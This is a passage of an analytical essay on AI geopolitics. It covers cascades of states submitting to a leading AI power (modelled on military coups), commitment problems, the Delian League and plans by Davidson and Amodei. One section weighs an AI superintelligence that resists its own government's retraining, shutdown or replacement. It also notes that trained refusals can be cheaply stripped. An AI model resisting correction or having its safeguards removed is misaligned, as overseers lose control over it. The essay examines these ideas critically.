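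The most willing state joins at once, which raises the leader's chance to 45 per cent. That is enough for the second state to join, which raises the chance to 50 per cent, and so on. By the time the most reluctant state decides, nine others have joined and the chance is 85 per cent, exactly that state's threshold. It joins too, raising the chance to 90 per cent.

If the first state's threshold is 45 per cent instead of 40, no state will join at 40 per cent, so none joins at all, even though the leader's technology and the other nine governments are the same as before. Someone who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that the governments in the first case were generally more timid than those in the second.

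A false rumour is enough to restart the run. Suppose that in the second world every government wrongly believes that one state has secretly joined, and so puts the leader's chance at 45 per cent. Two states have that threshold, so both join. They raise the real chance to 50 per cent, which is enough to bring in the next state, and the run continues until the chance reaches 90 per cent, even if a newspaper exposes the rumour after the first two have joined.

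All ten states may end up worse off than if none had joined. Three payoffs are the same as in the earlier example: 40 for joining a leader that wins, 50 for joining one that fails, and nothing for resisting one that wins. The fourth, for resisting a leader that fails, now varies from about 77 for the most willing state to about 277 for the most reluctant, which produces the ten thresholds. If nobody joins, the most willing state can expect 46 and the others expect more. After all ten have joined, each can expect only 41. But a state that then left by itself would usually do much worse. The most willing state, for example, would drop from 41 to about 12.

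So far each state has looked only at the current odds. If the most willing state foresaw the whole cascade and knew the others were waiting for it, it would refuse to start, because 46 is better than 41. It would still join if it thought the others were about to submit without it. States that expect a cascade can therefore start one, even if no far-sighted state would have started it alone.

### Soldiers who back the expected winner

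Nobody has yet observed a cascade of states submitting to an AI power. The closest evidence comes from military coups, in which officers have to choose a side before they know who will win, and may be killed if they pick the loser.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing power* (2014), treats coups as coordination games, which he defines as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Some earlier scholars treated coups as battles, which the stronger force wins, and others as something like elections, which the more popular side wins. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their own politics had little to do with which side they took, according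 to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). They backed whoever was more likely to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers.

On this account, coup plotters win by convincing the army that they have already won. They seize the radio station early, and their broadcast should announce that everyone important has joined them rather than explain why the government deserved to fall. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has defected.

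The bluff can also work against the stronger side. In August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders backed by the top generals tried to seize power. They had far more force than Boris Yeltsin and his allies, but Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and soon lost.

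Data on who leads coups broadly fit Singh's account. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, count 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, and other officers, mostly of lower and middle rank, in only 29 per cent. Colonels and majors usually command the fighting units, so one might expect them to succeed more often if firepower decided coups. In Singh's account, senior officers can use their connections to make the result look settled. But senior officers may also know better when a government is weak, which would produce the same gap without any cascade.

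Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, address a problem that the ten-state example leaves open, which is how to predict the outcome when "everyone joins" and "nobody joins" could each sustain itself. In their model, each potential plotter gets a slightly blurred impression of how strong the regime is, and joins if it looks weak enough. The regime's strength is the share of potential plotters needed to bring it down. If the impressions are almost perfectly accurate, everyone attacks when that share is below

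b / (1 + b),

and nobody attacks when it is above. Here b is what a participant gains from a successful coup divided by what he loses in a failed one. If the gain equals the loss, the tipping point is one half. If the gain is three times the loss, it is three quarters. A regime slightly on the safe side of the line looks completely stable, and one slightly on the other side falls to a unanimous attack.

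Baker and colleagues sorted real coup attempts by breadth of support and found that 71 of 82 broadly supported attempts succeeded, compared with 305 of 559 in a middle group and none of 198 narrow conspiracies. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because the data contain no count of participants, only descriptions such as "popular" or "conspiratorial", and a plot that the police break up early will look both narrow and unsuccessful. People may also join a coup because it is already winning. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given the theory's predictions only limited support, and that people often seem to think just a few steps ahead about what others will do.

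Singh's evidence is also limited, since seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana and his data leave out every coup before 1950. Orbach thinks this led Singh to underrate ideology. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers devoted to Hitler would not follow rebel generals while he was alive. Once news spread that he had survived, the plotters could no longer persuade anyone that the whole army was with them. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers were beginning to consider joining a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. These cases are evidence that beliefs matter, but coordination could still have played a part, because an officer who knew that his colleagues revered the emperor also knew what they would do.

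A 1967 coup attempt in Ghana is harder to explain with the theory. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, her review of the book for The Strategy Bridge, Beth Rabinowitz points out that the plotters controlled the news and had discouraged senior officers from opposing them. They failed because mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway. A few people who refuse to join the expected winner can be enough to stop it if they are in the right positions.

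### The penalty for choosing the wrong side

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) describes a coup as a coordination problem among an elite. Its success depends on the weight that people bring through arms, command and closeness to power, and adding people without that weight achieves nothing. Winners purge losers, so undecided members of the elite rush to join instead of waiting for others to take the risks.

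The ten-state example gave every state equal weight, which is unrealistic for AI. In the version where nobody joins, suppose that the most reluctant state makes much of the world's supply of an essential chip. Its joining adds 30 points to the leader's chance, while each of the others adds only 3. If the leader wins that state over with a special offer, the leader's chance jumps from 40 to 70 per cent, which meets the thresholds of seven more states. When those seven join, the chance rises to 91 per cent and the last two follow, so the leader has to persuade only one state to gain all ten.

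Capozza also finds that a reputation for savagery helps plotters, unless people expect the new rulers to be so vicious that they see no benefit in helping them win. He adds that selective terror protects a regime, while indiscriminate terror brings it down. This suggests that an AI protector's threats against holdouts will attract clients only while clients can expect to be safe.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch, Huck and Humphreys (2025), in *Political salience and regime resilience*, show how penalties can make people act against their own values. Citizens in their model either attack a regime or defend it. They prefer to act on their views, but the winning side punishes those who opposed it. In one illustration, only a third of citizens oppose the regime. The strongest opponent gains 0.5 from acting on his views by attacking, and the strongest supporter loses 1 if he attacks. The chance that the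 attack succeeds equals the share of citizens who join it.

Suppose the regime punishes failed attackers by 0.25, while victorious attackers would punish defenders by 1.5. When nobody else is attacking, an opponent attacks if doing so is worth more than 0.25 to him, which is true of a sixth of the population. The attack now has a one-in-six chance of success, so the expected punishment is higher for defending the regime (0.25) than for attacking it (about 0.21). The remaining opponents join, along with a few lukewarm supporters, and the share attacking rises to 36 per cent. If people keep adjusting in this way, it rises to 59 per cent, then 85, then 100, even though two thirds of the population prefer the regime.

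This run starts with sincere opponents, and if everyone cared less than half as much about acting on their views, even the keenest opponent would stay at home. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and colleagues conclude that a moderate rise in political passion can endanger a regime whose penalties are weak. If the regime raises its penalty from 0.25 to 0.6, no one attacks alone, but a shock that convinced citizens that more than a sixth of them would attack would still bring everyone out. Governments trying to hold a coalition together against an AI leader would face the same problem. Penalties for defectors can prevent a first defection, but they can fail once members widely believe that the coalition is collapsing.

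### From soldiers to states and firms

Officers in a coup may have only hours to choose a side, and often can't find out what the rest of the army is doing. Governments deciding whether to submit usually have months, and treaties and large data centres are difficult to hide, so holdouts have time to consult one another and correct rumours. Secrecy about unreleased models could still leave them somewhat confused, and very rapid progress in AI could give them less time to decide.

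A junta can imprison or shoot an officer who backed the other side in a coup. A state that joins the losing side of a technological contest normally survives, and a firm that picks the wrong AI supplier usually loses money and some years of work. This should make states and firms less desperate to guess the winner than officers are. The difference would shrink if the leading AI power gained a decisive strategic advantage, since it could then threaten a state's survival.

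Schweighofer-Kodritsch and colleagues assume that no citizen is large enough to affect the outcome. That assumption fits a small country or one company among thousands, but not a major chip-producing country, whose government can consider how others will respond to its decision and refuse to submit first. States can also hedge, whereas an officer ordered to march on the palace has to obey or refuse.

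Firms are probably more easily led than states to submit because others have. A bank's managers can follow their competitors to a new AI supplier without a vote in parliament, and may feel safer making the same mistake as everyone else than making one alone. A bank can also switch back more easily than a state can, unless the supplier's system has been built into all its operations.

The weakest part of the comparison with coups is the claim that each joiner makes the leader more likely to win. A coup's outcome depends on which soldiers take part, but an AI race may depend mostly on research inside a few companies. Most countries also have little computing power or chip production to add, though Taiwan and South Korea are exceptions. If each joiner in the original ten-state example added one percentage point instead of five, the first state would join, the leader's chance would rise to 41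 per cent, and no other states would follow.

A long cascade in which every state matters therefore seems unlikely. A short one seems more plausible, in which the few countries and firms that supply something essential submit first and many smaller ones then join a leader that would probably have won without them.

### How submission concentrates power

Some of what a client gives up goes directly to the leader. The client may sell it chips, invest pension savings in its data centres, let its best researchers move to the leader's laboratories, or hand over data from its hospitals and armed forces. A chip that goes to the leader cannot go to a rival, so the transfer widens the gap by strengthening the leader and depriving its rivals. Data are different because the client can keep a copy, but the leader may learn a great deal from them about the client's weaknesses.

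A client can also become weaker without handing anything over. If a country relies on its protector's model to defend its power grid, it has less reason to train its own specialists or pay for a domestic alternative. Ten years later its existing specialists may have retired, and the country could be unable to defend the grid alone even with all the chips it needed. This loss is slow and hard to measure, and rebuilding the expertise could take many years.

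Each submission also worsens the terms available to those who submit later. Suppose protection is worth 100 to a country, which could get 60 by working with the remaining holdouts instead. The protector can demand up to 40 in money or obedience before the country would do better to refuse. After most of the holdouts have joined the protector, the alternative may be worth only 20, and the protector can demand up to 80. Lane expected a monopolist of force to collect this tribute. Early clients are exposed to it too, because their alternative may have disappeared by the time their agreements come up for renewal.

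Finally, the authority that countries give a protecting state may end up with only a few people inside it. If ten countries submit, their ten cabinets might no longer decide whom to trade with and which systems to use for their defence. A president, a few officials and the head of one AI company might decide for all of them. The US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 already had that kind of reach. Past empires needed thousands of administrators and soldiers to manage their clients, and some of those people could refuse to cooperate. AI could remove that check by taking over their work. The protector's leaders might then become much more powerful at home as well as abroad.

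These effects reinforce one another but don't have to occur together. A country might send the leader nothing and still lose the ability to defend itself. Or it might sell the leader many chips on good terms and keep its engineers, its other customers and its freedom to stop selling.

### What can stop a cascade

A rival power can make the holdouts a better offer. In the ten-state example, it could raise the first state's threshold from 40 to 45 per cent by promising it a reward of about 6 if the leader fails, which would prevent the whole series of submissions. After five states have joined, the rival would have to promise the next state about 19 for the same five-point rise, because that state is less likely to collect the reward. Early offers can be smaller, but the rival has to know which government is closest to joining. Governments that notice this may pretend to be close to joining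 in order to get an offer.

Fear of the growing protector can also slow a cascade. Suppose that, once the first state has joined, the second expects only 36 from a victorious leader instead of 40. Its threshold rises from 45 to nearly 48 per cent, but the leader's chance of winning is only 45 per cent, so the cascade stops after one state. The same fear can also make resistance look worse. If the second state expects to end up at −4 instead of 0 after resisting a leader that wins, its threshold returns to 45 per cent and it joins. A leader that lowers the expectations of clients and holdouts equally may therefore lose no clients, provided that it still treats clients better.

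States that could stop an AI leader together might fail to do so even if they all fear it, with each waiting for proof that the others will act. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines a similar failure in dictatorships. It describes dictators as notoriously untrustworthy allies who often seek to strengthen themselves at their supporters' expense, and examines why ruling coalitions with the power to push back often don't.

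Public commitments can supply some of that proof. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized the state broadcaster, roughly as Singh's theory recommends. But President Erdogan was still free and addressed the country through an aide's iPhone. All the major opposition parties denounced the coup, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach argues that plotters in a modern country can no longer count on silencing the other side. An AI leader that claimed its victory was inevitable would have the same problem, as long as the holdouts could answer it publicly and together.

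A pledge to stay out works best from a state that might otherwise join early. In the original ten-state example, if the state with the 50 per cent threshold makes a pledge that the others believe, the run stops after two joiners and the leader's chance stays at 50 per cent. If the state with the 80 per cent threshold makes the pledge instead, eight states join first and the leader's chance reaches 80 per cent. The most reluctant states will probably be the most eager to sign, although their signing does the least to stop the run. A pact that takes effect only after enough states have signed would spare signatories the risk of holding out alone, but it would still have to attract governments close to accepting the leader's offer.

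## Whether a dominant protector can be held to its promises

A client usually hands over chips, data or control of its defences first, while the protector still needs them. In return, it gets a promise about how the protector will behave later, when the protector may no longer need anything from it. If the client can foresee that the protector will be able to gain by breaking that promise, the bargain may fail. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

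### Bargains that fail when power shifts

The standard analysis of commitment problems comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should be able to divide the stakes accordingly and avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon argues that they may fight anyway, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honour today's division once it can demand a better one.

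Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 1 a year. Both value each year's income at 0.9 times the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning the territory and the war would cost each side 1, so each can expect 4 from fighting. An even split would give each 5. But by next year one state will be strong enough to win a war nine times in ten. The other would then expect nothing from fighting (a tenth of 10, minus the cost of 1), so the stronger state could demand the whole territory. Even if the rising state gave away all of this year's income to keep the peace, the declining state would get only 1 by waiting. It therefore fights now for an expected 4, although both sides would have preferred the even split.

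Neither government in this example is greedy or mistaken about the other. Even if the declining state doesn't expect an invasion, it fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept". He thinks something like this happened in 1914. Russia was growing stronger, and its leaders might have liked to promise Austria not to push too hard in the Balkans, but such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

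Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power explain several apparently different kinds of conflict. In his simplest case, two states that care enough about the future fail to reach a bargain when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

Here Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the stakes that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a shift of more than 25 percentage points would ruin the bargain. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points. Two nuclear powers might therefore tolerate a big change in their relative strength. A conventional war against a country without nuclear weapons could be much less destructive, especially if the attacker's AI systems could disable its defences in a few days.

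Most clients could not fight an AI leader, which puts them in a weaker position than Fearon's declining state, which could still go to war. Their bargaining power comes from things they can sell or withhold, and selling those things can shift the balance of power against them. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is also a source of military strength. As long as each concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker side never fights, and the stronger side repeatedly demands as much as the other will accept. A country could sell its chips and give up its defence systems in the same way, through a series of deals that each looked better than a dispute.

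### When it pays a protector to keep faith

People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon points out that this incentive does not work if one side can eliminate the other. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a gunfight, but if one shoots the other in the back, the victim cannot retaliate.

A protector that still needs its client is in a different position. Let h be what the client contributes each year, in chips, money or diplomatic support. Let S be the one-off gain from breaking the bargain, for instance by taking over the client's factories and dictating its laws. Finally, let δ be the weight that the protector gives to next year compared with this year. If the contributions continue for as long as the protector keeps faith, and stop for good if it doesn't, they are worth h + δh + δ²h and so on, which adds up to h/(1 − δ). The protector does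 better by keeping its promise when

h/(1 − δ) ≥ S.

Suppose that S is 50 and δ is 0.9. A client that contributes 8 a year is worth 80 to the protector, so the promise holds. If AI systems take over half of what the client provides, its contribution falls to 4 and its worth to 40, and the protector gains by breaking its word. The break-even contribution is 5 a year. AI could also make seizure easier, for example by running an occupied country with few human officials. If that raised S to 100, even a client contributing 8 would be unsafe. A ruler who expects to lose power soon is also less reliable, because such a ruler has a lower δ. At a δ of 0.8, a contribution of 8 a year is worth only 40, which is less than the original S of 50.

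A protector's record of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems that it will keep its promises. If it delays breaking the bargain for a year, it collects the client's contribution for that year, h, but loses a tenth of S, its gain from the breach. With S at 50, a protector that intends to break the bargain still gains by waiting as long as the client contributes more than 5 a year. During those years it behaves the same way as a protector that would never break the bargain. The client may find out which kind it has only after its contributions have dwindled, when it has little left to withhold.

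A client that tries to become independent can lead the protector to break its promises sooner. If a client contributing 8 a year begins to rebuild its own defences, the protector may expect that seizing it next year will be worth only 30. Waiting is then worth 35 to the protector (8 now, plus 30 discounted to 27), while seizing the client now is worth 50. To avoid this, the client would have to rebuild quickly or secretly.

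The condition leaves out conscience, habit and opposition inside the protecting state. Many powerful countries have left small neighbours alone for generations, including some that contributed very little. S can be small if there is nothing worth taking, and a government that values other countries' freedom may count a seizure as a loss. Still, a client that relies on such restraint depends on the protector's goodwill, which may not outlast its present leaders.

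### Why a client may submit anyway

A client that can foresee its contributions dwindling should doubt the protector's promise from the start. This is a serious problem for the Vassal's Wager, a middle power's bet that its superpower ally will win the race to ASI and then respect its sovereignty. But a client may still have good reason to accept a promise it doubts.

Suppose that a country would get 10 a year under protection and 4 a year alone, but the protector is certain to betray it after five years and leave it with 2 a year from then on. With the same δ of 0.9, submitting is worth about 53 and staying out is worth 40, so the country submits because the five good years make up for the bad ones. If betrayal would leave it with −2 a year instead, submitting is worth only about 29, and the country should refuse.

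That second answer assumes a country can stay independent by refusing. If the leader would dominate it after five years anyway and leave it with the same −2 a year, staying out is worth only about 5, so the country submits even to a protector it does not trust at all.

### Athens and its allies

In 478 BC, after defeating a Persian invasion, a group of Greek cities formed the Delian League to continue the war under Athenian leadership. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the allies wanted Athens to lead because they hated the Spartan commander, Pausanias. Athens decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay, and set the first year's payments at 460 talents of silver. The allies were independent at this stage. They kept their treasury on the island of Delos and made decisions in a common council there.

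Athens soon used force against its own allies. When Naxos withdrew from the League, the Athenians besieged it, and Thucydides describes it as the first allied city to lose its freedom in breach of the agreement. Other allies lost theirs one at a time. Thasos rebelled in 465 BC in a dispute over silver deposits on the mainland, and Sparta secretly promised to help by invading Athenian territory. But an earthquake and a serf revolt kept the Spartans at home, and Thasos surrendered after a siege of about two years. After another failed revolt in 446 BC, Athens made the people of Chalcis swear never to rebel again and to denounce anyone who did.

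Thucydides blames the allies for part of this. Most of them disliked serving far from home, so they arranged to send money instead of ships. Their money paid for a larger Athenian navy, and when they revolted they had neither the resources nor the experience to fight it. The arrangement made them easier to conquer, which raised S, and less useful as fighting partners.

In the League, Athens went on collecting from the cities it had subdued, so the condition is wrong to assume that a client's contributions stop when the protector breaks the bargain. A client should therefore count only the part of h that the protector could not take by force. Silver is fairly easy to take, but a trained crew that rows willingly is much harder to replace. Today, a country that pays its protector in cash is much like the cities that sent silver. A country whose engineers run a chip factory that nobody else can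 operate is closer to the cities that kept their fleets, at least until AI systems can run the factory.

Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, was one of the few Athenian allies that still had a fleet when it revolted in 428 BC. Thucydides has its envoys tell the Spartans that Athens had subdued its other allies and was unlikely to spare Mytilene if it ever had the power to subdue it too. They say Mytilene could have trusted Athens more if the other allies had still been free, but Athens was growing stronger every day and Mytilene weaker. They argue that an alliance is safe only when each side is equally afraid of the other, and that whichever side first hoped to get away with breaking faith was certain to do so. The envoys wanted Spartan help and had reason to make Athens look bad, and Thucydides did not claim to record speeches word for word. But their reasoning is very close to Fearon's,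 since they chose to fight before their position got worse. Athens defeated Mytilene in 427 BC. The Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of the city and enslave the women and children, then met again the next day and spared most of them.

The allies did get some of what they had paid for, because the League kept Persia out of most of the Aegean for decades. The Delian League is only one case, which writers on empire tend to choose because it fits the argument well, and the American alliances formed after 1945 look quite different.

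### Leading states that bind themselves

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry examined how the winners of major wars used their new power, including Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1945. He argues that a far-sighted winner will accept limits on its power by working through shared institutions, rather than simply dominate everyone else. Domination takes a lot of resources and provokes resistance, and no state has stayed at its peak for ever. Shared institutions give weaker states a say in decisions and some assurance that the leader will neither bully nor abandon them. In return, they cooperate willingly, and the leader gets rules that still favour it after its lead has shrunk.

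NATO is one of Ikenberry's main examples. It tied American forces to the defence of Europe and gave the allies regular opportunities to influence American policy. He thinks it also helped that the United States was an open democracy, because foreign governments could follow the arguments in Washington and lobby the people making them.

Institutions can protect a client by linking its treatment to everyone else's. Suppose a protector has ten clients that each contribute 4 a year. Each is worth 40 to the protector, but betraying it would bring in 50, so none would be safe on its own. If all ten will leave when any one is betrayed, the protector would lose 400 to gain 50, so it keeps its promises. The Greek cities failed to show this kind of solidarity over Naxos. But if the protector becomes able to seize all ten at once, it can gain 500 and lose only 400, so solidarity no longer protects them.

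Events after the Cold War partly support Ikenberry. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal, but it did not turn on its allies, and NATO gained members. Institutions restrained the United States less in 2003, when it invaded Iraq without a Security Council resolution expressly authorising the war and against the objections of France and Germany. Even then, it needed its allies' markets and military bases, and it could not have conquered Britain or France without risking nuclear war.

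This evidence comes from a leader that still needed other states and could not have easily overpowered them. Ikenberry's reasons for restraint would mostly disappear if one state had a decisive strategic advantage that it expected to keep, because it could easily coerce others and would not need to prepare for decline. The restraint he describes seems to depend on weaker states keeping some power, even if much less than the leader has.

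Some of that power could belong to legislators or officials within the protecting state who can say no. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests giving the US Congress more control over first strikes, but finds that the wording would matter a lot. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon.

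### Making a broken promise expensive

A leader that wants others to trust its promises can try to arrange in advance that breaking them would hurt it. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney is pessimistic about outside enforcement, because countries that break treaties normally fear losing trade and military cooperation, and a state with a decisive advantage would, by definition, no longer fear this. He thinks a country that developed ASI alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage.

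*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries, who have much the same doubts as a protector's clients. It concludes that spending money to look trustworthy would not work. A state that secretly plans to dominate others has more to gain from their trust than a state with no such plan, so it would be willing to pay at least as much. Only a penalty triggered by the betrayal itself can help, and it has to be larger than the gain from betrayal. A damaged reputation probably wouldn't be enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners if the United States benefited. Leaders may also be replaced, or they may want different things once they have the power to get them.

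Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could do something similar with AI by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If the United States attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Money would be poor collateral, because a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time.

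Other proposals depend on technology that does not exist. One is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Another is to have important American systems shut down automatically if the United States strikes first. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool, and other countries would have to be sure that nobody was secretly building weapons without the restriction.

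*Demonstrating Restraint* is more hopeful about cases where other states have real doubts about whether dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether it would abuse that power. A modest increase in trust could then be enough to change their decisions. If they expect the American lead to be temporary, the promise only has to last until they catch up. The same should be true of clients, many of which will face this kind of uncertainty when they choose.

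### Davidson's plan for middle powers

The measures above rely on the leader wanting to reassure others. In a 2026 plan published by Forethought, a research organisation, Tom Davidson asks what the others could demand. He writes mainly for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of Europe. He expects American companies to build superintelligence under American jurisdiction, and says the United States might then produce, say, 99 per cent of the world's output. But he thinks it is still unclear whether America or China will build it first, or which would win the industrial race that follows. He argues that the United States therefore needs help, and that these middle powers should demand something in return.

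The plan has two stages, and Davidson thinks success at either one would be enough. In the first, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can. Above all, they should insist on access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces.

Allies lost such access in June 2026, and Davidson suggests several ways to secure it:

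- Middle powers could build secure data centres for AI companies on their own soil in return for guaranteed access. This would also strengthen the companies' hand against the US government.
- They could use American models widely, so that cutting them off would cost the companies a lot of money.
- Once the leading companies sell shares to the public, middle powers could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in exchange for guarantees.
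- They could give diplomatic and military support to American foreign policy, which would give Washington a reason to keep them strong.

Davidson also wants them to build things AI systems need to affect the physical world, such as factories, robots, batteries and solar panels, and to keep nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. He doesn't recommend that they try to build their own frontier models, because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

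Access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. A model creates economic value only when combined with things like factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, and most of those are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, the owners of the factories and brands could keep much of the gain. This is plausible for the early years, but less so if the leader's AI systems learn to build better factories at home. That would be the same fall in h that undermines the protector's promise.

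All of this leverage depends on having another superpower to deal with. Davidson argues that if the United States withholds its best models and China offers its own, middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider. The threat would be most useful while the two superpowers were close in the AI race, because losing a supplier could then decide it. But a dominant China would face the same temptation to break its promises as a dominant United States. The threat is much more useful to Taiwan or South Korea, which make advanced chips, than to Britain, which would need the chipmakers to bargain on its behalf.

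To guard against a sudden American change of mind, Davidson suggests a kill switch, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project. Under a deal that exchanged chips for access, the allies would have an agreed means of destroying American data centres if Washington withdrew the access. In the condition, this adds a penalty to what the protector would lose by breaking its word. With h at 4, δ at 0.9 and S at 50, the threatened loss must be at least 10, or at least 20 if there is an even chance that the United States could disable the switch first.

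Washington seems unlikely to give allies a switch that could destroy its data centres except under great pressure, since an ally could use it for blackmail. The allies might also be afraid to press it, because destroying the data centres would not restore their access and would carry the same risk of retaliation as bombing them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme are not credible, because neither superpower could carry them out without nuclear weapons. If both sides had installed a switch in advance, the allies would not need to get through American defences, but they would still have to decide to use it.

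### An AI that refuses to crush other countries

The second stage applies if middle powers see the United States heading for total dominance anyway. Davidson thinks they should first demand a pause or slowdown in AI development. Washington might refuse, especially if it saw little danger of losing control of its systems, and a pause would only delay the problem. So he thinks they should also demand that any superintelligence refuse to help anyone crush them. The United States could still use it to become as rich as it liked. Other countries would fall behind economically, but their citizens could be very rich by today's standards and live free of American interference. Davidson adds that the system might guarantee them equal access to frontier AI.

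Such a refusal would reduce S to zero, so the promise would hold even if the clients contributed nothing. Davidson thinks the United States might not be giving up much, since ruling other nations isn't one of its important goals. In return it would get their economic cooperation and have less reason to fear attacks on its data centres or threats of nuclear war.

Davidson's main objection to his own idea is that an AI system's refusal can bind the United States only if it withstands everything the United States might do to remove it. American leaders could retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. They could also pass new laws, or send the army to destroy the data centres it runs on. If the system could resist all of that, the United States would have permanently handed political and military power to an AI. Davidson thinks this might be deeply unpopular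 and seem insane to Americans. Other countries would also have a new problem, because their safety would then depend on an AI system.

Verification would be just as difficult. Inspectors could perhaps check how developers had trained the system, but they would also need to know whether any combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it later. Davidson compares that second judgment to predicting who would win a civil war.

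Nobody can yet build the more modest version reliably either. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and that anyone who has a model's internal parameters can cheaply remove its trained refusals. A model that refused to plan an attack might still help with ordinary research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse. Preventing this would mean locking in the behaviour of every later generation of AI, so a mistake in the original rules could become permanent. Somebody could also use the same technique to lock in much worse rules.

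Davidson expects any realistic version to be gradual. The United States would hand more and more control to systems that refuse to crush other countries, with no clear moment at which humans could no longer take it back. As long as humans could take it back, the clients would still depend on American goodwill. He also worries that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could speed up its development.

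Davidson wants other governments to press now for the US government to disclose the rules that its powerful AI systems follow, and for developers to design military AI to obey international law. These governments will have less influence over how the United States designs its systems as its lead grows. A future administration could reverse either measure, but would probably find it harder to do so without other governments noticing.

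## Weaker states that bet on one superpower

The best-known plan for gathering other countries around a leader in AI comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would try to get clearly ahead in powerful AI, if only temporarily. Members would secure their chip supply, build bigger models quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.

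Amodei expected the coalition to grow until its worst adversaries were isolated and better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the victory that liberal democracy seemed to have won when the Soviet Union collapsed that year.

He returned to the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members of his coalition would share chips, deny them to outsiders, coordinate safety rules, and defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyber defences and intelligence. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit less like-minded countries that met its standards.

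Amodei wants membership in the coalition to become increasingly attractive and staying outside less so, which amounts to starting a cascade on purpose. In the earlier example, a country joined once the leader's chance of winning passed 43 per cent. If the coalition raised the payoff for joining a victorious leader from 40 to 60, and cut the payoff for resisting one from 0 to −20, the threshold would fall to 27 per cent.

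The 2026 essay also promises members full authority over their own affairs, yet they would have to stop selling chips to outsiders and meet common standards on surveillance and weapons. These would be the ordinary limits of an alliance if all members had an equal say over them. But most of the coalition's frontier models would come from American companies, and Washington could press its view by restricting access to them, as it did in the month the essay appeared.

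A critic in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and complains of a leader who had just invaded one sovereign country and was trying to starve another. Even if a client state rejected the critic's politics, its safety would depend on whoever governed the leading democracy, where voters can replace a friendly government with a hostile one.

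### A race that both sides could lose

The physicist Max Tegmark answered Amodei in October 2024 with *The Hopium Wars*, in which he calls the entente a "suicide race". He argues that the winner of an ordinary arms race comes out ahead, but a suicide race ruins both sides as soon as either finishes. Tegmark is worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people. He thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. If the democracies race to build it, he argues, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

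Amodei accepts that people could lose control of such systems, so he and Tegmark disagree mainly about how likely this is. They may also disagree about how bad it would be if a dictatorship won. Someone who expects AI to make dictatorships permanent will run larger risks to stop one from winning.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when a superpower would want to stop racing. It finds that a moratorium on artificial superintelligence can serve a state's own interest once the harm from an uncontrolled system exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy.

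A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the risk. Suppose two equal superpowers are racing. Winning with a controlled system is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and an uncontrolled system costs each side 100. If both stop, each keeps 40. If p is the chance that the winner loses control, racing is worth

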